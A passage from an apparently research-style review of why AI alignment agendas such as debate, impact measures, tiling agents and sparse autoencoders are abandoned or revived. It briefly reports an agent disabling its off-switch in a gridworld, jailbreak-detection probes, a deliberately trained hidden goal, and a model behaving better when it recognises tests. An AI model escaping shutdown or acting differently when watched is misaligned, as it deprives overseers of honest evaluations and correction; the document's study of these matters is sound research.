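Successors may lack knowledge that the departing researcher never wrote down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, in the early 1970s. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory had succeeded using published information alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success. If an alignment agenda also depends on unwritten knowledge, capable people could try to continue it, fail and wrongly conclude that it was hopeless.

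Debate probably needed less of this tacit knowledge. Barnes and Christiano published their rules, examples of obfuscated arguments and a method for making more. A proof is also easier to reproduce from a paper than a laser is. Still, most of the theoretical progress came from people who worked directly with Irving, as Collins's account would predict. We would also expect this if Irving simply hired or attracted the people most interested in debate. If a group that had never spoken to him extended the theory, that would be better evidence that the papers were enough.

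A second difficulty is that the people best able to take over may have agendas of their own. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), Nate Soares argued that researchers with their own vision of how to solve alignment rarely combine their efforts. If he is right, established leaders who decline to adopt an abandoned agenda may simply prefer their own ideas, so their refusal is weak evidence against it. The pattern isn't universal, since debate did attract several groups. It also applies less to students, engineers and people from neighbouring fields, who have no competing agenda of their own. If an agenda's champion spends years trying to recruit them and gets nobody, low promise becomes a more likely explanation.

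John Wentworth's *The field of AI alignment* gives a reason to doubt that uptake shows an agenda's worth. He imagines two newcomers. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob studies debate, gets some modest results and keeps his funding. He argues that as this repeats, the field fills with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. If he is right, uptake shows only that an agenda can produce publishable results.

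One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, since there is little point in working on a problem that nobody can advance. Another found the argument insightful. Both can be right, because a problem's promise depends on its importance as well as its difficulty. The test should therefore be whether successors made progress on the obstacle that stopped the original work. By that standard, the prover–estimator protocol is much better evidence of debate's promise than another experiment on reading comprehension. Wentworth's story also shows why it is hard to interpret cases where nobody takes up the work. Alice examined a hard agenda and declined it for good reasons, but she may leave no public record, and a historian could easily conclude that nobody had looked.

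Work can also continue under another name, as much research on debate now does under the heading of scalable oversight. But a definition of uptake broad enough to include all of it may include too much. Irving said in 2022 that debate in the most general sense is just having models critique themselves, and by that standard a large part of modern AI training would count. It is safer to count only work on the original problem of how a weaker judge can get the truth from stronger systems by making them compete. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for example, examines how debate could work when the AI system's advantage comes from what it has learned, not from faster computation. Barnes and Christiano left much the same problem open in 2020.

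Finally, people may take up the work because it is fashionable or funded. In *UK AISI Alignment Team*, Hilton (2025) named scalable oversight as the team's initial focus. The team's research agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, set out a plan to find and pay experts outside alignment to work on well-defined subproblems. A UK AISI funding call included obfuscated arguments among these subproblems and ranked debate among the most promising approaches. Australia's government also paid for *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Irving helped write AISI's agenda, so a surge of papers after 2025 could partly reflect one advocate's influence over a budget.

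Funding alone can't explain the earlier uptake, since the human experiments of 2022 and 2023 came before AISI's programme. A grant also can't make a proof correct, but it can explain why people attempted the proof and why they chose debate over a neglected agenda that was just as promising. Funding may also have drawn outsiders into the life-science subfields they entered after a leader's death, since grants rose there along with papers. Seeing whether researchers continue with debate after their grants end would help show how much the funding mattered.

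### Could AI agents run the test?

The test would be easier to run if AI research agents could resume dropped agendas. Nobody would have to risk a career on an unfashionable idea, and every attempt could leave a complete record. In his 2026 interview, Irving said that Resolution, the organisation he co-founded, would spend heavily on automating alignment research. He expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because proofs give a system a clear signal of success. This is a plan for new research, and it doesn't show that agents have resumed any dropped agenda.

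If agents do try, their successes will be far more informative than their failures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent makes progress on 30% of promising agendas and 2% of unpromising ones. One success would multiply the odds that an agenda is promising by 15, while one failure would multiply the odds that it is unpromising by only 1.4, the same as the two human refusals in the earlier example. A hundred failures by the same agent would add little more evidence if they all had the same cause.

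Agents could also repeat the bias Wentworth describes, since they will do best on problems whose answers a computer can check. They might quickly extend the theory of debate for stable problems without making progress on whether the questions that matter most are stable. Someone would have to judge whether a new theorem deals with the obfuscated arguments Barnes found in her physics debates, or only with a version that is easier to prove things about.

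## What do unsolved problems left behind show?

Researchers who leave an agenda they championed usually leave behind a list of open problems. A long list is only weak evidence that they abandoned promising work, because a problem can stay open for at least four reasons.

| Why the problem is still open | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried it | No drafts, code or grant applications; qualified people who say they never looked; quick progress by a later newcomer with tools that already existed |
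| Attempts failed | Dated attempts by different methods, each with a note on where it broke |
| It was badly posed | A later restatement, a proof that no answer can meet every requirement, or experts who can't agree on what would count as an answer |
| It no longer mattered | Another method that makes an answer unnecessary, or a change in the AI systems people build |

An unsolved problem supports the view that the exit cut promising work short only if the problem was neglected. Even then the support is limited, since people may have ignored the problem because they rightly expected to get nowhere, and might have kept ignoring it if the researcher had stayed. Neglect is also the easiest explanation to infer by mistake, because a failed attempt that nobody wrote up looks the same as no attempt.

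Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that a problem no theory has solved counts for little against any of them, because it may not be clear whether the problem is genuine or which theory ought to solve it. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, was such a problem for much of the 19th century. In Laudan's view, an unsolved problem becomes an anomaly, and damages a theory, once a rival solves it. By that standard, the problems the agenda left open are poor evidence against it until somebody solves them by other means.

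### Penalising side effects

An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an AI agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. AAMLS listed such measures among its eight problems, but their main advocates were Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind. In the standard example, an agent must cross a room, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Its designers want it to go around the vase without being given a list of every object it might break. Krakovna told AXRP in May 2021 that this might be easier than specifying everything people want, and that many imagined AI catastrophes are side effects of some other goal.

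*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the state of the world after the agent acts with a baseline, such as the state if it had done nothing. Relative reachability is the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each one is for the agent to reach than from the baseline, with states that are easier to reach counted as zero.

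They tested relative reachability in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. A cruder penalty, which checks only whether the agent can restore the baseline, treats the two routes alike, because either push leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box to push it back. Relative reachability gives the corner route a larger penalty because it measures the share of states that each push puts out of reach. In an invented example, if the corner push puts 12 of 20 states out of reach and the push to the right puts 3 out of reach, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.15.

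Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, extended the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal, a Q-value measures how well the agent could achieve it after taking a given action. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* adds up the changes in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

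penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale, where the scale is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing and λ sets how cautious the agent is. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designers meant, so they can still correct it after a mistake. AUP penalises gains in these abilities as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent that escaped being shut down would incur no penalty for the abilities it had kept.

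The invented Q-values below show how this works for the box.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Push box into corner | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |
| Push box to the right | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 |

Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67, which gives a penalty of 0.27 for pushing the box into the corner and 0.07 for the safer push. Reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1, but it also ends the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the agent incurs the full penalty of 0.67 and keeps 0.33. Ignoring small penalties for ordinary steps, the corner route yields about 0.06 and the safer route about 0.26. With λ above 1, the agent would never finish its task. With λ at 0.01, the penalties for the two pushes would differ by only 0.003, while a two-step detour would lose about 0.008 if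 each step of delay reduced the reward by 0.4%, so the agent would push the box into the corner.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five gridworlds. They normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough in the box world. This suggested that the ability to achieve one goal is closely tied to the ability to achieve others.

The simplest version of AUP failed in a world where an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step, with each later step worth 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference between the two, so it is only 1, even though the agent has escaped shutdown for good. The proposed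 remedy is to simulate several steps ahead before comparing the two choices, which requires a model of the world.

At the end of 2020, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, and a colleague reported a larger test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (TurnTrout and nealeratzlaff, 2020), a spotlight paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They used SafeLife, a set of randomly generated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live, die and spread by fixed rules, so one careless move can wreck patterns across the board. A single auxiliary goal, generated automatically, replaced the 30 used before. Agents trained with the penalty completed their tasks with modest overhead and avoided many but not all side effects. Although the test was still in a gridworld, Krakovna told AXRP that the results were encouraging and that SafeLife was, as far as she knew, the most complex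 setting in which anyone had tested an impact measure.

### What the champions left open

In the same interview with AXRP, about a year before she said she had moved on, Krakovna set out the problems she thought remained:

1. The baseline. Every choice she had examined led to odd behaviour somewhere.
2. Chance. If a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating some sushi, the agent should let it happen when it happens and leave the sushi alone otherwise. Comparing with the average outcome doesn't achieve this.
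3. Butterfly effects. An agent might serve Charlie apricots when he wants biscuits because this will eventually change how he votes. Ignoring such effects lets the agent exploit them, and penalising them creates other strange incentives.
4. The penalty weight. Her advice was to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent did something useful, but a step that is too large could skip the safe range altogether.
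5. Realism. Nobody had run the basic test of an agent crossing a lifelike room full of vases, or shown that the measures work when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

Attempts to find a suitable baseline have failed. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating it removes options. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed as it would have been anyway. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But an agent using this baseline that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it, because doing nothing at that step would also leave it open. By 2021, Krakovna had changed her mind about this baseline and thought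 there might be no elegant answer.

Krakovna had also attempted the problem of chance. Her fix compares the agent's world with one that has the same random events, which is possible in a simulator but not in the real world. The problem of butterfly effects looks badly posed, because nobody had a good definition of which effects were butterfly effects. An older requirement, that the measure work without any knowledge of human values, was also badly posed. Whether a spilled bucket of water is harmless or a disaster depends on whether anyone needs the water, and Krakovna agreed with a colleague that no useful measure could ignore this.

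Only the realistic tests count as work that nobody had tried. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a January 2021 paper from outside the two champions' teams, treated impact regularisation as a rough substitute for telling an agent which parts of its environment to leave alone, and examined the remaining difficulties. Other people therefore knew about the open problems while both champions were still active.

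### Why Turner and Krakovna moved on

Turner doubted the practical value of impact measures well before he stopped working on them. In a February 2020 post under the name TurnTrout, he argued that low-impact agents would keep the world safe only until somebody weakened or dropped the penalty. He valued the work mainly as "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. The post predates the SafeLife paper, so his doubts did not come from a failure there.

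TurnTrout was blunter in a retrospective at the end of his doctorate in 2022. He called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He said he had stuck to problems with clear boundaries because proving theorems felt good. That admission deserves some weight, since it is unflattering and he was proud of the research in other ways.

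The researcher found that he had lost hope in AUP and several unrelated approaches after he became excited about another theory, which starts from how human values form. He gave the new theory about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution. He didn't claim that anyone had refuted AUP, and his new understanding seemed to offer no specific objection to it or the other approaches. He suspected that he had clung to the old ideas while he had nothing better, so his loss of confidence was partly a judgment about the new theory.

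TurnTrout's original AUP proposal treated a reward function as a statement of the agent's goals. In a note he added later, he says he now considers this a misconception, because rewards shape an AI system during training without necessarily becoming its goals. If he is right, part of the agenda was badly posed. A penalty could still make trained agents more careful, as it did in SafeLife, but it would not define their goals.

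In a comment on the retrospective, Krakovna agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and said that she too had moved on. She gave no other reason and didn't say when.

Similar verdicts from two champions are better evidence than a verdict from one, but her comment was a reply that began by agreeing with him, so it adds less than a separate account would. Two things suggest that she was not simply deferring to him. In the same comment, she disagreed with him about his work on why AI systems tend to seek power, which he also wished he had stopped sooner but she thought was useful. And in May 2021 she had already told AXRP that the conceptual side excited her most and would be valuable even if nobody ever used an impact measure in an advanced system.

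Both researchers, then, had been working largely for conceptual clarity, and an agenda with that aim can end because it succeeds. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains the AUP paper but takes its title from the later work on power. Once the two researchers understood impact better, the remaining engineering problems may have offered them little, even if somebody else could have solved those problems.

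The case also shows why criticism is hard to date. By 2019, a LessWrong discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, had collected objections, and defenders had answered some of them. One defender conceded that a value-neutral measure might be impossible but argued that a measure only had to be easier to design than a full account of human values. The main doubts were public about three years before Turner wrote his retrospective, so his exit is unlikely to have caused them.

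### What became of the problems

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) directly addresses Krakovna's problem of the penalty weight. It keeps the form of AUP's penalty but allows scores other than Q-values and adjusts λ while the system is running. It uses conformal methods, related to the conformal prediction described earlier, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

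In a simple scheme of this type with a target of one bad outcome in 20, the system raises λ by 0.95 after each bad outcome and lowers it by 0.05 after each good one. Over 20 steps with one bad outcome, the rises and falls cancel, so λ settles where the target rate holds. This is more systematic than lowering λ by hand until the agent moves. But it requires somebody to observe the bad outcomes and survive them. That is reasonable for a clumsy assistant, but the scheme is little help against the single irreversible disaster that first motivated impact measures.

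This progress came roughly four years after Turner declared the approach pointless, which suggests that his exit left at least one tractable problem behind. It doesn't show that the problem would have been solved sooner if he had stayed, because he had lost interest in it and the methods came from statistics. The 2026 paper also takes the baseline action as given, so it makes no progress on the problem that Krakovna found most troublesome.

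Another group has extended the topic in a direction that neither champion listed. In the talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith discussed changes to what other people know or believe. A robot that tidies away someone's keys may break nothing and still leave the owner with a false belief about where they are. Her group's agents consider how their actions affect the future well-being and agency of others, and she called the problem understudied. Her group's work shows that others took up the general question of side effects, but not whether the problems of chance or butterfly effects had answers.

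Realism is the hardest item to classify. Krakovna hoped to see household robots learn useful features of a room and then apply the penalty to those features. The field has since moved to language models, for which a room full of vases is not the obvious test. A problem that people neglected in 2021 may therefore have stopped mattering in its original form by 2026, and we can't tell from an old list whether it went unsolved because of neglect or because it lost relevance.

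### Can a reasoner trust its successor?

In contrast, one person kept working on tiling agents after almost everyone else had stopped. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent tiles if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The problem is how the first agent can trust its successors to keep its goals when it can't foresee everything they will do.

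Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the central difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it wants to build an equally capable successor that uses the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, so it needs a general principle that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe.

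Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, prevents this. If a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the claim itself. A system that could prove this about every claim could therefore prove every claim, including that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true. The agent can endorse a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation loses a little reasoning power.

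*Seeking Collaborators*, a November 2024 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, describes the work that followed. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed reflective oracles, which let agents that reason with probabilities form beliefs about themselves. But the oracles assume that an agent can look ahead to the output of any computation. This sidesteps the problem of trust, because it is easy to trust someone whose every move you can foresee. Logical induction, published in 2016, dropped the assumption, and Sam Eisenstat used the method to prove a limited tiling result.

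The *tiling agents* page on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, includes technical attempts from May 2014, April 2015 and August 2018, and several posts by Demski from late 2024 onwards. Post counts are a crude measure of effort, and Demski mentioned many unpublished results. But he also wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of no one else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. The work had declined well before he left MIRI in August 2024, around the time MIRI closed its agent foundations work, so the closure can't explain most of the decline.

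Demski attributed part of the neglect to timelines. Tiling results were still far from offering practical advice, and people who expect advanced AI soon have little reason to start. He still thought that probabilistic tiling had clear open problems and easy gains. If he was right, researchers had neglected work that could make progress. But he was recruiting collaborators and seeking funding when he said this. He also said that researchers could solve this whole area without learning much about when people can trust AI.

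The Löbian obstacle itself stayed open for a different reason. In a reply under the post, the writer, evidently Demski, explains that he has lost interest in the approach. He thinks probabilistic guarantees can be strong enough, and that proving every action safe is a worse aim than proving properties of the system as a whole. The obstacle is therefore a poor example of a promising problem left behind, because the last person on the agenda had chosen to go around it.

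### What the resumption proves

Demski took on four mentees in spring 2025, through a programme that asked for ten hours a week. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026, two of them became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, a paper he had drafted in 2024. That paper treated self-modification as a special type of action with certain and known effects. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, let any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which he called an incremental improvement. He had no funding for the mentoring when he announced it, but later secured support for 2025 and 2026.

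He has continued to recruit through MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. The MATS page *Abram Demski* describes a project on when a logical inductor representing human scientific progress should trust another representing AI progress. The project applies the old question about machines trusting copies of themselves to people who have to trust machines.

The revival shows that the agenda could still attract newcomers and produce papers once someone offered supervision. It doesn't show that the people who left were wrong, since they could have expected modest papers and still preferred other work. It also isn't an independent test, because Demski had never stopped working on the agenda. His mentees did take it up, but he chose their problems and supplied the first draft.

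A better test would be whether the new results needed new tools. If they required only logical induction, somebody could have found them in 2017, and the gap looks like neglect. If they depended on later ideas, the earlier researchers may have been right to wait. Demski planned to build on both logical induction and more recent work about agents that are unsure of their own values. He wrote in 2026 that most of his hope came from a new theory of concepts by Eisenstat.

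### Judging promise without counting researchers

The number of people working on an agenda is a poor measure of its promise, since an exit can reduce it directly. Laudan's rate of progress has the same problem if we measure it per calendar year. Suppose twelve people obtain six results in two years on one agenda, and one person obtains one result in two years on another. The first agenda produces results six times as fast, but each result took four person-years of work, compared with two for the second. Progress per person-year is the fairer measure after a champion leaves, though for tiling it would rest on a handful of results and an unknown amount of unpublished work.

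Whether an agenda deserves more work depends on its importance as well as its speed of progress. Between 2018 and 2020, impact measures progressed quickly, from hand-built examples to random goals and then to a single learned goal in SafeLife. By speed alone, they deserved more work at the end of 2020. Turner's verdict makes sense only if he thought the problems AUP was solving hardly mattered for AGI. Tiling has progressed slowly, but Demski considers its question perhaps the best motivated in theoretical AI safety. Two people can therefore agree on all the results and still disagree about which agenda to revive.

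The philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt argued in *Indices of Theory Promise* (1992) that scientists constantly appeal to a theory's promise when choosing what to pursue, but philosophers had said little about how to assess promise. She proposed looking for several signs, or indices, rather than one measure. She wrote about scientific theories, but the approach suits small agendas because any single measure of them depends on very few people.

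An idea may be sound if different starting points lead to it. Krakovna first proposed a formula that seemed to capture impact. She later started from the question of why side effects matter, answered that they spoil tasks people may want done in future, and derived a penalty that was the same as relative reachability in worlds without chance. She found this reassuring, and it is evidence that the concept was sound, whether or not anyone developed it further. But the derivation failed when events were random, and her open problem about the sushi began there.

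## What can be learned where only one of the two causes was present?

AAMLS, debate and impact measures each lost people and came to seem less promising at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change set them back. In two other cases, one cause was present largely without the other. A Google DeepMind team kept its jobs but turned to other work after getting disappointing results from a popular technique. MIRI's agent foundations team lost its jobs even though MIRI praised its results. Neither case isolates a single cause as well as a researcher's sudden death does in the life sciences, but both come from alignment research.

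### A technique and its test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a neural network's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, most of which mean little by themselves. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. One pattern might appear when the text contains a question mark, and another when it mentions violence.

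McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns the activity *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*(*x*), nearly all of them zero. A decoder then uses those strengths to build an approximation of *x*, written *x̂*. Training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty, λ, for each active feature. Suppose λ is 0.1. Two features that leave an error of 0.5 give a loss of 0.7, and five features that leave an error of 0.3 give a loss of 0.8. The SAE prefers the two features, even though they describe the activity less accurately.

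Mechanistic interpretability teams study how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's team were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study their basic science. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. The team could measure how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's internal activity and how few features it used, but could not tell from either measure whether the features were useful.

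In March 2025 eight members of the team, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, published a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They tested them on detecting prompts in which a user wants help to do harm, including prompts that use a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training.

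The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's raw activity and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do well on prompts like its training examples. But a probe can use all of those numbers, so it might also learn accidental patterns, as the network in the tank parable learned to detect brightness. A classifier limited to a few SAE features seemed less likely to do this, so the team expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

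The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 1,014 similar ones and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar set came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

The linear probe's chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on the similar prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features could, and they also did well on the similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

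Another comparison suggests that the SAE discarded information the probe needed. When a linear probe used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activity, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained further on chats. The probe put about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order with the reconstruction, compared with at most about one in 1,000 with the raw activity.

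### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least for now. They said their own results were disheartening but would not have been enough to make them do this. Other projects had found similar weaknesses in using SAEs to steer models or make them forget something. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They reported in a summary of that paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives even in difficult conditions. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, were among the paper's five authors, so it is not a fully independent check.

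None of this refuted SAEs. Smith and colleagues listed several possible reasons for the failure. The model might not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the SAEs might have learned the right concepts imperfectly, which better training could fix. The researchers suspected a mixture and said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

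The SAEs had also helped improve the linear probe. While inspecting the most useful SAE features, the researchers noticed that one responded to question marks. Questions appeared only in the harmless training data, because the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which would probably have misled the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such patterns without SAEs.

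About eight months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team announced a broader change. It had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would choose problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest method first. It described its earlier reliance on reconstruction scores as a significant tactical error. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. He now thought SAEs were good for suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what to look for, but worse than simpler methods when they already have a concept in mind.

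A loss of staff can't explain the decision. In July 2025 the podcaster Wiblin still described Nanda as running the team, and six of the eight people who published the negative results later wrote the *Gemma Scope 2* paper. They had salaries, computing power and, by their own account, a lot of freedom to choose their work. The decision followed the experiment, and the scores and doubts are on record, so the reasons for it are much easier to check than Taylor's reasons for leaving AAMLS.

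In the terms used here, though, the decision was a departure, because the researchers largely stopped doing the fundamental work even though they kept their posts. The case shows that disappointing results can be enough to make champions leave an agenda, but not what happens when they persist with one that has lost promise. The results may not have been the only influence, however. The team also gave rapid AI progress as a reason for its later change of approach, because newer models made it possible to study behaviour that had previously been hypothetical. Some researchers might have moved to those topics even if the SAE results had been better.

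### Who carried on with SAEs

Other groups had mixed results. Anthropic had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting prompts about the misuse of biology, while Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits SAEs and related tools with several discoveries, including a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and signs that a model plans ahead. The evidence of planning came from Anthropic's work with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation and not just its activity.

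Work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also supported the DeepMind team's doubts about SAEs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers took the average difference in the model's activity between prompts about tests and prompts about real use, and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not improve on this simple subtraction, although many people had hoped they would supply cleaner concepts for this purpose. Lindsey's team still uses SAE features freely when it explores a model.

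By September 2025, McDougall and colleagues were describing a "surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models carry out complicated behaviour. In response, they trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released them on 19 December and invited other researchers to use them to audit AI agents and investigate jailbreaks. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, but hoped others would find them useful.

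So nine months after the negative results, there was no sign that other people's use of SAEs had collapsed. The researchers who described a "surge" were releasing SAEs themselves and had reason to stress the demand, and they were describing the use of SAEs, not attempts to improve them. Work on the original hope that SAEs would reveal a model's true concepts may have declined while their use as a tool grew. The two are hard to separate because some improvements serve both purposes. For example, the new release used Matryoshka training, which reduces a known fault in which one feature absorbs part of another.

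One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change of course, arguing that nobody can foresee the practical use of the most important discoveries, so demanding quick results would discourage them. The team conceded that this might be true and said its members disagreed about how much basic science to do. Another commenter, long sceptical of the field, thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years. He blamed the approach's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability. If he is right, a champion's prestige can keep an agenda going after its promise has faded, which would delay its decline and make it look sudden.

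The team's new agenda, *pragmatic interpretability*, has also become a field of its own, with an entry in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* that lists Nanda among others. Some people who might have improved SAEs are therefore now working on other tools. That would reduce work on SAEs even if no further negative result appeared.

### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI's team worked on agent foundations, the organisation's older agenda. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. It said it was still supporting various technical research programmes.

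Two months later, on 14 June, MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, both had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results from such work "within the relevant timeframes", and they had turned to other priorities. MIRI also praised the team's "stellar work".

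The team's end was announced at short notice, but its members had known for longer that its future was in doubt. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that the decision process had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year. Comparing the team's output before and after June would therefore underestimate the harm, because the process that ended the team had already slowed its work.

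### Was time the real reason?

When MIRI's leaders explained that results would not arrive in time, they were judging how slow the research was as well as how much time was left. The two are hard to separate, because whether an agenda can finish in time depends on both. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away.

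If time had been the only problem, a long halt to AI development would have solved it, and MIRI was campaigning for one. A commenter under the newsletter asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research that could use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that it still funded some alignment research, expected to fund more, and was open to projects whose value depended on a halt. But he said its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular, although he thought it was good that the work existed.

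This reply suggests that the closure reflected doubts about the agenda as well as timelines. Agent foundations had already been a smaller part of MIRI's research for several years. But the doubts were about future progress, not errors in past results. At the end of 2025, another employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He contrasted the team with a 2020–2021 research push that he thought had been a good bet but had produced essentially nothing.

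A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. According to a summary posted under MIRI's update at the end of 2024, MIRI's reserves would last about two years. Its leaders had also considered fiscal sponsorship, under which the team would have raised its own funds while MIRI provided legal status and administration. They decided against it, even though it would have cost MIRI relatively little.

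The closure was therefore not independent of the agenda's prospects. But at least some of the researchers kept hope when the sponsors lost it, so what happened next gives some idea of how an agenda fares when its researchers still believe in it but no longer have an institution. It is weaker evidence about outsiders, who may have stayed away because they shared the sponsors' view of how much time was left.

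Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, closed in April 2024 after years of administrative conflict with its parent faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising. It would be a cleaner example of displacement, except that its staff worked on many subjects and the closure scattered colleagues as well as leaders.

### What the former members did

Demski says several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly as before. He planned to keep working mainly on tiling agents, but a little over a month after losing his job, he had found no funding. He set up a page where readers could support him directly. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to earn a salary, though somebody soon signed up for a new $500 tier.

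Demski's prospects improved slowly, but the mentees he took on the following spring brought in people from outside the old team. Eisenstat was also producing new theory, so Demski was not working alone.

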